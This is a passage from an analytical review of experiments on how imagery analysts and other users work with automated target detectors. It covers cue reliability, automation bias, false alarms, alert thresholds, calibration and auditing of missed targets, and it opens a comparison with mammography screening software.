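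The last two columns of the table give the criterion that the average rates imply.

| Boxes that were right | Targets marked, no boxes | Targets marked, boxes | Non-targets marked, no boxes | Non-targets marked, boxes | Criterion, no boxes | Criterion, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.6% | 71.0% | 17.7% | 27.3% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 69.1% | 68.6% | 23.6% | 23.3% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 33% | 65.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 20.8% | 0.12 | 0.38 |

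In a study by Setter and colleagues, analysts marked more targets and more non-targets when the boxes were mostly correct, and fewer of both when the boxes were mostly wrong. Boxes that were right half the time made almost no difference. The boxes' reliability had no significant effect on how well analysts could tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity, or d'), so the researchers concluded that the boxes had only changed how readily analysts called something a target.

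With only 12 analysts, the experiment could have missed a modest change in sensitivity. The published differences in d' are about 0.2 at the two extremes, but their signs contradict the values printed beside them, so it is unclear whether sensitivity rose or fell. The paper also doesn't give separate counts for boxed and unboxed targets. When most boxes were wrong, the analysts may have rejected real targets inside boxes they had been told to distrust, or the boxes may have distracted them from targets elsewhere.

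Shifting the criterion can still be useful. Setter and colleagues point out that if a detector gave each object a confidence level, analysts could find more targets without more false alarms by accepting high-confidence objects more readily. Suppose an analyst with a d' of 1.5 judges 100 high-confidence objects, 80 of them targets, and 100 low-confidence objects, 33 of them targets. With one neutral criterion for all 200, the analyst finds 87 of the 113 targets and raises 20 false alarms. With the best criterion for each group, the analyst finds 96 and raises 19. The gain depends on the detector picking up something that the analyst doesn't, and on its confidence levels being accurate.

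### More confidence but no more accuracy

In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (1997), See, Davis and Kuperman tested 12 volunteers at a US Air Force base. None had used radar operationally, though nine had taken part in earlier experiments with radar images. The volunteers looked at 180 images twice, once with four boxes on each image and once without boxes. Every image contained a Scud missile launcher, a truck chosen to resemble it and a communications van. The volunteers had to click on the launcher and rate their confidence from 1 to 6.

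The analysts found the launcher in 79 percent of the images both with and without boxes, and took about the same time. With boxes, their average confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4. At the most cluttered site, among scattered pines, confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8, while accuracy went from 63 to 62 percent.

A detection program placed the boxes, and in a third of the images none of them was on a vehicle. See and colleagues broke down the percentage of correct answers by what the boxes surrounded.

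| Boxes on the image | Open ground | Beside a treeline | Scattered pines | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| Four, all on background | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| Four, including the launcher and truck | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| Four, including all three vehicles | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

They concluded that four false boxes were worse than no boxes, and that boxes on all three vehicles helped. Both conclusions may be right, but the comparison is weak because the first row is an average over all 180 images, while each of the other rows covers a different 60. The program probably missed vehicles in images where they were hard to see, and people would have struggled with those images anyway. The overall scores with and without boxes matched, as they would if the boxes had no effect on accuracy and the three sets of images just differed in difficulty.

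The rise in confidence does not have this problem, because it comes from comparing the same images with and without boxes. However, when all four boxes were on background, the volunteers answered more slowly and were much less confident than when the boxes included vehicles. A supervisor who treats an analyst's confidence as a sign of accuracy should still expect it to be higher when boxes are on the screen.

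### Targets outside the boxes

Attentional tunnelling occurs when people keep their attention on cued places at the expense of everything else. Yeh and Wickens tested for it in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), with 16 military personnel who piloted a drone and looked for camouflaged targets in the terrain. The display cued some of the targets, and the cues were correct either every time or 75 percent of the time.

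The cues helped people find the targets they expected, but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. Yeh (2000) reports in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* that when an unexpected target appeared together with a cued object, people detected it more often if the cueing was only partly reliable. People have a reason to keep looking when a cue is sometimes wrong. Analysts may therefore be most likely to miss something new when their detector has an excellent record on known launchers.

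Having other tasks to do may make this worse. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), half of the 16 participants also had to actively navigate the terrain. Yeh attributes the effect of navigating to its extra demand, which changed how people performed when cues were unreliable. A video analyst who is typing in several chat rooms has a similar problem.

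Some neglect of unboxed scenes is reasonable. Suppose 10 scenes in 1,000 contain a launcher, and a detector boxes 8 of the launchers and raises false alarms in 42 empty scenes. A launcher is then present in 16 percent of the 50 boxed scenes but only about 0.2 percent of the other 950, so an analyst short of time should start with the boxes. But launchers are also about five times rarer in the unboxed scenes than in the whole set, which should strengthen the low-prevalence effect. An analyst could search the unboxed scenes carefully and still miss a larger share of the launchers in them than before the detector was introduced.

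Tunnelling doesn't appear in every experiment. Gardony and colleagues looked for it in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), with 40 active-duty soldiers guarding a checkpoint in virtual reality. The soldiers judged from camouflage patterns whether an approaching figure was a friend or an enemy, and reported any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. In some blocks of trials, a yellow box or a soft glow marked the approaching figure and, by mistake, three or four civilians. The soldiers reported 87.5 percent of the civilians in the windows, and the markings made no notable difference to that rate.

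This does not really contradict Yeh and Wickens. A civilian appeared in about 80 percent of the trials, always in one of the same four windows, and kept moving. The soldiers knew what to look for and where. The experiment suggests that people can watch for a second, familiar event while a box is on the screen, but it did not test whether they would notice an unexpected target.

### Following a mark that is wrong

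The other mistake is to accept what the machine has marked. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people do this. Fifty-six students wore headsets that overlaid cues on a real room containing 48 objects built from toy bricks. They studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then had to find it. Without cues, they chose the right object about 65 percent of the time.

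An arrow pointing to the object raised accuracy and cut search time. For half the students, the arrow was wrong in 17 percent of trials. In those trials the object was missing and the arrow pointed to a lookalike that differed in two features, so the right answer was "not present". The experimenters had warned these students that the cues might be unreliable, but their accuracy was 89 percent when the arrow was right and 13 percent when it was wrong. A small map that highlighted the object produced nearly the same result.

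A third cue kept the picture of the target in view. With this cue, accuracy fell from 80 percent when the target was present to 43 percent when only the lookalike was. Warden and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to closer checking, since students could compare the object with the picture instead of with a memory. The picture and the arrow aren't fully comparable, because the picture still showed the true target and did not direct anyone to the lookalike. But comparing them gives a rough idea of how much harm the arrow did, as students chose wrongly 57 percent of the time with the picture and 87 percent of the time when the arrow pointed to the lookalike. Each student saw only two trials with only the lookalike per cue, so these percentages are imprecise.

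Warden and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which soldiers received cues that were right 85 percent of the time. The cues appeared either on a hand-held display or as an arrow laid over the soldiers' view. The arrow helped soldiers more than the hand-held display when it was right and hindered them more when it was wrong. A detector's box lies directly on the image, so it probably resembles the arrow more than the hand-held display.

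Following a mark is automation bias only when the analyst does so against other available evidence. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017) reports an experiment in which 28 soldiers looked for human figures in virtual reality, by day and by night, and identified them as hostile or friendly. One version of the detector was more likely to find hostile figures, another friendly ones, and a third was equally likely to find either. The cues helped the soldiers detect figures, especially at night, and the soldiers also identified cued figures more accurately.

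The soldiers' criterion for calling a cued figure hostile changed with the detector's bias. That was sensible, because if a detector mostly finds hostile figures, a figure it marks is more likely to be hostile. But Reiner and colleagues found that the soldiers moved their criterion less than they should have, a common result that psychologists call "sluggish beta". For an observer with a d' of 1.5, the best criterion for a boxed object is about 0.46 when a third of the boxes are right and −0.92 when 80 percent are. Few people are likely to move that far. They may therefore trust a good detector too little and a bad one too much, without having any general bias towards machines.

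### Are misses or false alarms worse?

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) compared the effects of a detector's misses and false alarms in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*. They asked 140 civilians (students and online workers) to click on every tank in a series of grassland scenes, with no time limit. Small tank icons marked what a simulated detector had found. For one group, the detector's only errors were missed tanks, and for the other, they were houses marked as tanks. The detector's reliability ranged from 25 to 100 percent.

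When the detector missed tanks, people searched longer and never did worse than without help. When it gave false alarms by wrongly marking houses, they spent less time on each scene and missed more tanks than without help, even when the detector was fairly reliable. They missed these tanks even though the detector had correctly marked every one with an icon. The effect was strongest for distant objects, which are harder to check. Overall, people whose detector gave false alarms were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people whose detector missed tanks.

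This ratio is probably too high. At 25 percent reliability, the group whose detector missed tanks had 36 tanks to find in nine scenes, while the group whose detector gave false alarms had nine tanks and 27 marked houses. People miss rare targets more easily, whatever the detector does. Monfort and colleagues also report that people with a false-alarm-prone detector clicked on twice as many wrong objects, but this figure is a share of clicks, which tends to rise when there are fewer tanks to click on. The shorter search times are better evidence that false alarms made people give up.

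The experiment also doesn't show that a detector's misses are harmless in real work. The participants knew that an unmarked tank was likely and what it would look like. An analyst working with a good detector may go months without finding an unmarked launcher, and Yeh and Wickens's results suggest that people stop looking in that situation.

A common rule of thumb, based on reviews of many kinds of automation, is that a machine must be right about 70 percent of the time before it helps. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, found that this threshold varied widely for target search, depending on the type of error, the distance to the target, whether people had to find a vehicle or identify it, and which outcome the researcher measured. So a buyer can't judge a detector by one reliability figure. How many false alarms an analyst can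 tolerate in each image is a separate question.

### Do users notice that they are doing worse?

Trust calibration is how closely a user's reliance on a machine matches its reliability. In the 2018 experiment, trust varied with the detector's reliability to a similar extent in both groups, although false alarms damaged performance far more than misses did. Monfort and colleagues infer that people were partly unaware of the damage. The groups also rated their workload similarly, but people whose detector missed tanks felt more drained afterwards, probably from the effort of making up for the misses.

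The inference is plausible but indirect, since participants were asked about the detector and not about their own accuracy. Someone could trust two detectors equally and still know that one made the search harder. See and colleagues have more direct evidence, because their volunteers rated their own answers and became more confident without becoming more accurate. Neither experiment gave participants feedback during the task. Analysts rarely learn about their misses either, so they have little chance to correct a false impression.

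### Experiments with a working neural network

Most of these experiments used simulated detectors, whose errors the researchers chose. Deza, Surana and Eckstein (2019), in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, tested a real neural network of a common type. They asked 120 people to search outdoor scenes, each containing 20 human figures, for up to three who held weapons. The network drew red boxes around the figures it classified as armed and blue boxes around those it classified as unarmed. Each person completed two 20-minute sessions. The boxes appeared in both sessions, one or neither, so the researchers could separate the effect of the boxes from that of practice.

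The boxes reduced false alarms and led people to look at a target sooner, usually by the third fixation. They did not significantly reduce the number of targets that people never looked at. Deza and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity (d') between the second sessions of people with and without boxes.

They also divided people according to whether their hit rate in the first session was above or below the network's. With boxes, the average d' was 3.13 in the better group and 2.62 in the weaker one, while the network alone scored 2.78. The division nearly guaranteed that the better group would beat the network. The weaker group's result is informative, though, because its members could see all of the network's answers and would have scored higher by copying them. The weaker group also spent less time on each image with the boxes on, about 9 seconds compared with 14 for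 the better group.

The network had an easier task than an operational detector because it boxed only human figures, never empty ground. The searchers were not analysts, and with up to three armed people in a scene, the targets were far from rare.

There appears to be no public experiment from 2025 or 2026 that pairs serving imagery analysts with a modern detector, though armed forces may have run such tests in secret. The closest recent work is on other kinds of assistance. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, 2026), 13 people played a rescue game on a grid while a large language model suggested where to go. The advice made them more efficient, but they did not save significantly more victims, and their gaze shifted from the map to the chat window. People who had done well on two short attention tests kept checking the map, while the others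 relied more passively on the advice. With so few players this is only weak evidence, but it is relevant to analysts who now ask an AI assistant about detections without looking at the imagery.

### How well do the remedies work?

The easiest remedy is to tell analysts how often the boxes are right. The Israeli analysts knew the figure and adjusted in the right direction. Setter and colleagues recommend giving analysts valid reliability figures, and Reiner and colleagues suggest disclosing any known bias towards hostile or friendly targets. Neither experiment shows how much being told the figure helped, because Setter and colleagues gave it to the analysts in every block with boxes, and an expert might have worked it out anyway. A general warning seems to do much less. Warden's students knew that the cues could be wrong and still followed the arrow to the lookalike almost every time.

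Telling analysts what share of a detector's boxes are right can also do harm. An analyst who hears that the share is 80 percent will accept more boxes. If the detector is being used on unfamiliar terrain where only a third are right, most of the extra boxes the analyst accepts will be wrong. Someone has to measure the share again for each new region and type of target.

Graded highlighting makes parts of an image stand out more or less strongly according to the detector's confidence. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer note that human experts typically reject boxes drawn around likely targets. They found that people consistently searched still images better with graded highlighting than with boxes. It also lets an analyst see that a place just below the alert threshold is doubtful, whereas an ordinary display would leave that place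 unmarked.

Gardony and colleagues had less success with a soft glow. Soldiers gave it an average frustration score of 45, compared with 38 for boxes and 36 for no marking, and several said it hurt their eyes. The glow had a grainy texture that may have flickered as the figure moved, which is a reason for caution about using such effects on moving video. But the glow carried no information about confidence, so the experiment didn't test the main idea. For still satellite images, Kneusel and Mozer's result is more relevant, although they didn't test serving analysts.

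More detail beside the box can worsen results. See and colleagues describe an experiment by Entin, Entin and Serfaty in which people could request a simulated detector's identification of a boxed object. One version gave the closest match, another added a confidence rating, and a third listed the three closest matches in order. The list of three gave the best results when the detector raised few false alarms and the worst when it raised many. Most participants said they would prefer one match with a confidence rating when time was short. In a later experiment, people given a match and rating were more accurate than people without help but took about 25 percent longer to decide, a delay that matters mainly for live video.

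Hiding the boxes until analysts have finished an unaided search should in principle keep them from tunnelling and from accepting the first box too quickly. None of the military experiments described here tested this. See and colleagues let their volunteers switch the boxes off, but the boxes were already showing when each image appeared. The case for hiding them at first therefore rests mainly on medical imaging, where radiologists show similar biases.

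In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested a related method on 25 students, most of them in military training, who played the commander of a convoy protected by drones. An eye tracker followed their gaze over the main map display. If something important changed and the student had not noticed it within three seconds, a warning appeared or part of the screen blinked. The students made better decisions with these cues, and 88 percent of them did not notice the cues. The cues were based on the simulation's complete record of events, so the students never received a false one.

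Imagery software could show each box only after the analyst had moved past that place without looking at it. The analyst would then make the first search unaided and see far fewer boxes. This method would catch search errors, but it would miss a launcher that the analyst had looked at and mistaken for a lorry, unless the software also compared the finished report with its own list of detections.

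## Where should the detector's alert threshold be set?

Lowering the alert threshold shows analysts more of the real launchers, but also many more false alarms. The best setting depends on how rare targets are, how harmful each kind of error is, and how well analysts judge a long list of alerts. The last of these is the hardest to calculate.

### Precision when targets are rare

Suppose a detector screens N image tiles, and a share π of them (the prevalence) contains a target. If its recall is R, it flags NπR targets. If F is its false-positive rate, the share of empty tiles it flags, it also raises N(1 − π)F false alarms. Its precision is therefore

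precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F].

When targets are very rare, nearly all flags are false alarms and precision is close to πR/F, where π is the prevalence of targets, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. Halving the false-positive rate then almost doubles precision, while raising recall from 80 to 95 percent improves it by less than a fifth.

The table shows an invented example. A million tiles contain 100 targets, at most one per tile, and an analyst needs 10 seconds to judge each alert. The detector can run at a low threshold (A) or a higher one (B).

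| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| True alerts | 95 | 80 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| All alerts | 10,094 | about 1,080 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| Time to judge the alerts | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| Share of true alerts that analysts confirm | 70% | 90% |
| Targets found | about 67 | 72 |

Both columns imply a d' of just under 4, so they could describe the same detector at two settings. There are 9,999 empty tiles for every target, so a false-positive rate of 1 percent would produce about 100 false alerts per target. With recall at 80 percent, at least half the alerts would be right only if the detector flagged no more than 80 empty tiles in the million.

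The confirmation rates are invented too. They are lower under A because only one alert in 106 is true there, compared with one in 13 or 14 under B, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. With these rates, analysts find more targets under B than under A, in about a ninth of the time. A would match B if analysts confirmed 76 percent of its true alerts. If they confirmed 90 percent under both thresholds, they would find about 86 targets under A and 72 under B. Choosing the better threshold therefore requires testing not just the detector but also how well analysts judge the alerts at each setting, including how often they accept false ones. If they wrongly accepted 1 percent of the false alerts, there would be 100 false reports under A and 10 under B.

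### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

The standard calculation assumes that analysts judge every alert correctly. Let a miss cost M and a false alarm cost K. If a tile has probability p of containing a target, hiding it costs pM on average, and showing it costs (1 − p)K. Showing it is cheaper when

p > K / (K + M).

If a miss is 600 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag every tile with more than a 1 in 601 chance (about 0.17 percent) of containing a target. At this ratio, A and B in the example are equally good, because moving from B to A adds 15 true alerts and about 9,000 false ones, or about 600 for each true one. Checking a false alarm takes 10 seconds, so checking 600 takes 100 minutes. If that time is the only harm false alarms do, A is the better choice when finding one more target is worth more than 100 minutes of an analyst's time.

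With the invented confirmation rates, however, A is worse no matter how serious a miss is, because it takes longer and finds fewer targets. Each extra alert lowers the share of alerts that are true, which makes analysts slightly less likely to recognise the targets they are shown. The standard formula leaves out this effect and therefore sets the threshold too low.

According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers usually set alarm thresholds very low in safety-related work to miss as few critical events as possible, and most of the alarms are false.

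### Why the same score can mean different things

The cost formula requires a probability, so engineers first have to calibrate the detector's confidence scores. They run the detector on images whose contents they already know and record how often detections at each score are right. A common method, isotonic regression, fits these results with a curve that never falls as the score rises. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) applied this method to a system that uses sound to warn of hidden road hazards, fitting the curve on some recordings and testing it, unchanged, on others. Testing on separate recordings matters because a curve nearly always looks more accurate on the data used to fit it.

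Even a well-fitted curve can give the wrong probabilities when prevalence changes. Suppose engineers calibrated a detector on tiles of which half contained a target, and 90 percent of tiles scoring 0.9 contained one, which is odds of 9 to 1. In the million-tile example, empty tiles outnumber targets by 9,999 to 1, so the odds for a tile with the same score are 9 to 9,999, or a chance of about 0.09 percent. That is below the 0.17 percent needed when a miss is 600 times as bad as a false alarm, so a tile scoring 0.9 would not be worth showing.

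A single raw-score threshold seldom suits every region, because launchers are more common in some regions than in others. Around a missile base where one tile in 100 holds a launcher, a tile scoring 0.9 has about an 8 percent chance of containing one and clearly warrants an alert. Unfamiliar terrain can also change the scores. If engineers recalibrated the detector for each region, one probability threshold could serve all of them, provided that errors were equally harmful everywhere.

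How much an error matters depends on the class of object. Missing a mobile launcher is usually much worse than missing a lorry, so launchers should have a lower threshold. But the rarest classes are the hardest to calibrate. If only five test detections of a launcher fall near a given score and four are right, the true proportion of correct detections near that score could be anywhere from about 30 percent to almost 100 percent.

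### How many false alarms per image?

Military researchers have mostly studied alert load, the number of alerts an analyst must judge in a given time, by counting false alarms per image. See and colleagues reviewed several of these experiments in their 1997 report on radar cueing. In one, Jauer, Quinn and colleagues (1986) had people pick out targets in synthetic aperture radar images with and without a program that marked likely targets. The probability of choosing correctly was 0.67 both without the program and when the program added three false alarms to each image. It rose to 0.90 with one false alarm per image and 0.93 with none. Jauer and colleagues recommended no more than one false alarm per image. They also varied the radar's resolution, which may explain some of the gap between aided and unaided performance, but probably not the drop from 0.90 with one false alarm to 0.67 with three.

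Fulkerson (1980) had people look for missile sites, depots, convoys and armoured battalions in radar images. The program always marked the true target, along with one, four or eight false alarms. Compared with having no marks, people were significantly faster and more accurate only when there was one false alarm. The results with four did not differ significantly from those with one. Participants found more than four distracting, but also found too few disconcerting.

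See and colleagues concluded from such studies that a detector works best with a hit rate of at least 70 percent and at most four false alarms per image. That false-alarm limit seems too high. In Fulkerson's experiment, a detector with four false alarms did not significantly improve on unaided search, and in Jauer's, three were enough to remove the benefit.

The figure of 70 percent comes largely from users' opinions. In *User acceptance of intelligent avionics* (Becker, Hayes and Gorman, 1991), people looked at infrared images marked by 16 simulated detectors, with hit rates from 30 to 90 percent and four levels of false alarms. After each image they could see where the real targets were. They rated every detector as having some tactical value, but none scored above about 60 out of 100. The only two that scored above 50 had hit rates of at least 70 percent and no more than one false alarm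 per image. In a second experiment, cutting false alarms below one per image did not raise the ratings, so a designer who had reached that level would please users more by improving the hit rate.

The tank-search experiment by Monfort and colleagues suggested that people can misjudge how a detector affects them, so their ratings are a weak guide to where to set the threshold.

A limit on false alarms per image is also a poor guide to precision when most images are empty. Fulkerson's marks always included the target, so even with eight false alarms, one mark in nine was right. Suppose a scene covers 400 of the tiles in the invented example. Threshold A would produce about four false alarms per scene, and B would produce four in every ten scenes. B easily meets the limit of one per image, yet 93 percent of its alerts are false. None of these experiments shows how people treat alerts that are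 wrong so often.

### Do people start ignoring the alerts?

Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore alerts or respond to them more slowly, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. Psychologists also distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when there is no alert. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

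Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target under control while checking a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. Some students had no aid. Others heard spoken alerts from an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both imperfect aids were right in 60 percent of trials.

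| Aid | Sensitivity (d') on the gauge | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| 32 false alarms, no misses | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| 32 misses, no false alarms | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Students whose aid raised false alarms did worse than students with no aid. They still agreed with 93 percent of the true alerts, but took about four times as long to respond to them as students with the perfect aid did. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students were checking the gauge before answering. These students also controlled the joystick less well even when the aid was silent, so false alarms reduced their reliance on the aid's silence as well as their compliance with its alerts. Misses reduced only reliance. One explanation is that people notice a false alarm at once and come to distrust the whole system, but may not notice a miss.

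The groups had only seven or eight students each, and an aid that gives a false alarm in four out of five normal trials is close to useless. The students were also told after every trial whether they had been right, which analysts rarely are. But analysts could plausibly be slow to check doubtful alerts too. If these alerts took them twice as long to judge, the 28 hours under threshold A would become 56.

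Monfort and colleagues found that people became more likely to accept the detector's false marks as those marks increased, which is nearly the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. Checking every mark on a cluttered landscape is tedious compared with checking a gauge twice, and the participants had less reason to persist than a soldier would.

A smaller change in threshold had much weaker effects. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), Knocton, Hunter and colleagues asked 70 people, mostly students, to find mines in sonar images, half of which contained a mine. They ran the same simulated detector at two settings. The stricter setting raised false alarms in 12 percent of the empty images and missed 22 percent of the mines, while the looser one raised false alarms in 24 percent and missed 10 percent. The detector's overall accuracy was about 83 percent at both settings.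 Participants were right 81 percent of the time with the stricter setting and 82 percent with the looser one. In a later block without the detector, after they had practised, they were right 84 percent of the time.

Knocton and colleagues told half the participants the detector's false-alarm rate. Those participants trusted the detector more, and their own criterion for reporting a mine hardly changed between threshold settings. The uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the detector raised more alerts. Telling people about a change of threshold may therefore keep their judgement steadier, although it did not make them more accurate. At least 79 percent of this detector's alerts were right, so the experiment cannot show what happens when most alerts are false.

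In real work, air traffic controllers can evidently do their job despite many unhelpful alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft getting too close. They found that 47 percent of the alerts were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of such alerts at en-route centres were a nuisance, as were 91 percent of the warnings that an aircraft was too low.

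Controllers can probably do so because they are watching the traffic anyway. Wickens and colleagues found that they often acted before the alert sounded. An analyst who searches the whole scene and uses the detector's marks as cues is in a similar position. An analyst in a machine-first workflow sees little except the alerts, so has no independent picture of the scene to rely on.

### When a very low threshold worked well

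The best case for a low threshold comes from a study of people who draw boxes around faces in video so that software can blur them. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) divided 78 professional annotators into three groups. One group worked by hand, one corrected boxes from a "restrained" system that kept only faces with a confidence score of at least 0.8, and one corrected boxes from a "zealous" system that kept anything above 0.01.

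Annotating a 30-second video took 1.05 hours by hand, 0.91 hours with the restrained system and 0.73 hours with the zealous one. The zealous group had higher recall than the restrained group, but their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were almost the same. The zealous system helped both novices and experienced annotators.

Xu and colleagues had watched annotators beforehand and noticed that wrong boxes were much easier to fix than missing ones. Two mouse clicks removed a false box from every frame in which it appeared, but adding a missing face meant drawing a box and adjusting it over many frames. The system could therefore safely propose too many boxes.

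The two systems differed in more than their thresholds. They used different software to follow faces from frame to frame, and the zealous one also removed duplicate boxes and any track shorter than ten frames, which made a great difference. Before anyone corrected its boxes, the zealous system had an F1 score of 90.9 percent, which requires a precision of at least 83 percent. Threshold A in the invented example has a precision below 1 percent, so Xu's result does not support using it.

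Imagery analysts also cannot always reject a false alarm in two clicks. If they had to compare each suspected launcher with last month's image, and this took two minutes instead of 10 seconds, reviewing the alerts at threshold A would take 336 hours. The cleaning may be the most useful part of Xu's design for them, since merging duplicate alerts and dropping fleeting ones leaves fewer to review without raising the threshold for other detections.

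### Fixed thresholds, budgets and graded alerts

With a fixed threshold, analysts know what score triggers an alert, and recall stays fairly stable as long as the imagery resembles the test data. But the number of alerts can vary widely from image to image. See and colleagues used a detection program that ran at one setting across all the flights in their data and marked from 0 to 51 places per image.

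Some sensors will let soldiers adjust the alert threshold. Monfort and colleagues advise limiting how far they can move it, or training them first. A soldier who fears missing a real threat has a strong reason to lower the threshold, and may not notice when the extra false alarms begin to make the search worse.

An alert budget is based on how many alerts people can check. *Evidence of Absence* sets a maximum false-alarm rate and chooses the threshold that catches the most hazards within it. It also converts the rate into false alarms per hour, which is easier to picture. Allowing false alarms in 1 percent of short stretches of sound gave 58 an hour, or about one a minute. Allowing 5 percent gave 262 an hour. These figures are rough because the recordings contained only about six minutes of hazard-free driving, so the figure of 58 an hour comes from just six alarms.

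For stored images, software can also rank all the detections and let analysts work down the list until their time runs out. See and colleagues used a similar method, showing only the four highest-scoring places in each image. But with a fixed number per image, the software must mark four places even when there is nothing to find. Ranking across the whole collection avoids this, provided the scores are calibrated well enough to compare across regions and classes. Ranking does not suit live video, because nobody knows whether a higher-scoring detection will come a minute later.

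A fixed budget for reviewing alerts is most dangerous when the number of targets suddenly rises. Suppose analysts in the invented example have three hours, enough for 1,080 alerts, and an enemy disperses its forces so that 1,000 tiles contain targets instead of 100. Threshold B would now produce about 1,800 alerts, 800 of them true. Analysts who stopped after three hours would leave about 720 unread, probably including many real targets. The budget therefore needs an exception so that analysts review every alert above some high probability. A sudden rise in the number of these alerts is also a reason to call in more people.

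Graded alerts mark detections as likely or merely possible. Kneusel and Mozer's graded highlighting helped people search still images. However, in a dissertation on conflict alerts, Colcombe found that adding a middle level did not offset the harm that a lower threshold did to people's other tasks. Xu and colleagues tried labelling boxes "Certain" and "Uncertain" in a pilot study, but dropped the labels because they confused annotators and made the work more complex.

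It may be better to use the grades to decide who looks at an alert and when. Strong detections could go to an analyst immediately, while weak ones could wait for a quiet shift or be shown only for areas of special interest. Analysts would then have no extra label to interpret, and strong alerts would not be buried among thousands of weak ones.

None of these procedures can make up for a poor detector. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) calculates that a person can gain the most from a yes-or-no alert when the person and the machine are about equally good at telling targets from non-targets. If the machine is much worse and the person trusts it too much, the pair can do worse than the person alone.

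### Auditing the images that raised no alert

Analysts' verdicts on alerts show how precise a detector is, but not how many targets fell below its threshold. To estimate those misses, somebody has to search unflagged images. In the invented example, threshold B leaves 20 targets among 998,920 unflagged tiles, or one in about 50,000. Analysts would have to examine about 139,000 randomly chosen tiles for a 95 percent chance of finding even one. At 10 seconds each, that would take 386 hours, compared with three hours for the procedure being checked.

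A small audit can find no targets even when the detector has missed many. If analysts search 3,000 random unflagged tiles and find no target, they can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged tiles contains one. That would still allow for nearly 1,000 missed targets.

Auditors can do much better by searching more heavily where misses are likely. About 9,000 tiles fall between thresholds A and B, and they contain 15 of the 20 missed targets. Searching a random tenth of these tiles takes two and a half hours and would find one or two targets on average. Each target found counts as ten, because the auditors searched one tile in ten. Statisticians call this weighting importance sampling.

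*DISCount* (Perez, Maji and Sheldon, 2023) used a detector's output in this way to choose which images people should check. The method corrects the detector's count and gives a margin of error, so people can stop checking once the estimate is accurate enough. On tasks such as counting damaged buildings in satellite images, it needed a ninth to a twelfth as much labelling as simple random checks. *IS-COUNT* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimated the numbers of buildings, cars, brick kilns and swimming pools over large areas, in some cases from as little as 0.01 percent of the satellite images.

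Such methods are less suited to military targets, because missile launchers are far rarer than kilns or swimming pools and may be deliberately hidden. A well-camouflaged launcher may get a very low score, so auditors must also search some of the tiles that the detector rates as almost certainly empty. In the example, about 990,000 tiles score below threshold A and contain the other five missed targets. If auditors searched 900 of these tiles and found one target, they would estimate that the 990,000 tiles contained 1,100 targets, far more than the actual five. Much more often, they would find nothing and their estimate would be too low. The method is right on average, but a single audit can be badly wrong, so auditors need to combine results over months.

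The auditors will miss targets too, especially when nearly every tile they see is empty. Supervisors can mix in tiles with known targets to measure how many the auditors catch. If the auditors catch 70 percent, supervisors should divide the estimated number of detector misses by 0.7. This assumes that the planted targets are as hard to see as the ones the detector missed.

Audits are most reliable just below the threshold, where they are also most useful for setting it. If auditors find about one target for every 600 tiles there, the organisation knows roughly how much more time analysts would spend for each extra target that a lower threshold would show them.

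## What do mammography and baggage screening show about people working with detectors?

Breast screening and airport baggage checks both have ways to count misses, which armed forces mostly lack. When a woman falls ill with a cancer that screening missed, researchers can check whether the radiologist, the software or both passed her last screening images as normal. Two radiologists read every examination in Germany's programme, and its records show that it detects about 70 percent of cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Real bombs are too rare at airports to measure how often screeners miss them, so the authorities insert images of fake bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags and record how many the screeners find.

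### The first detectors for mammograms

US regulators approved the first detection software for mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in 1998. It marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist decided whether any justified calling the woman back for more tests. Few clinics used it until 2002, when the public insurance programme Medicare began to pay more for it. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74 percent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

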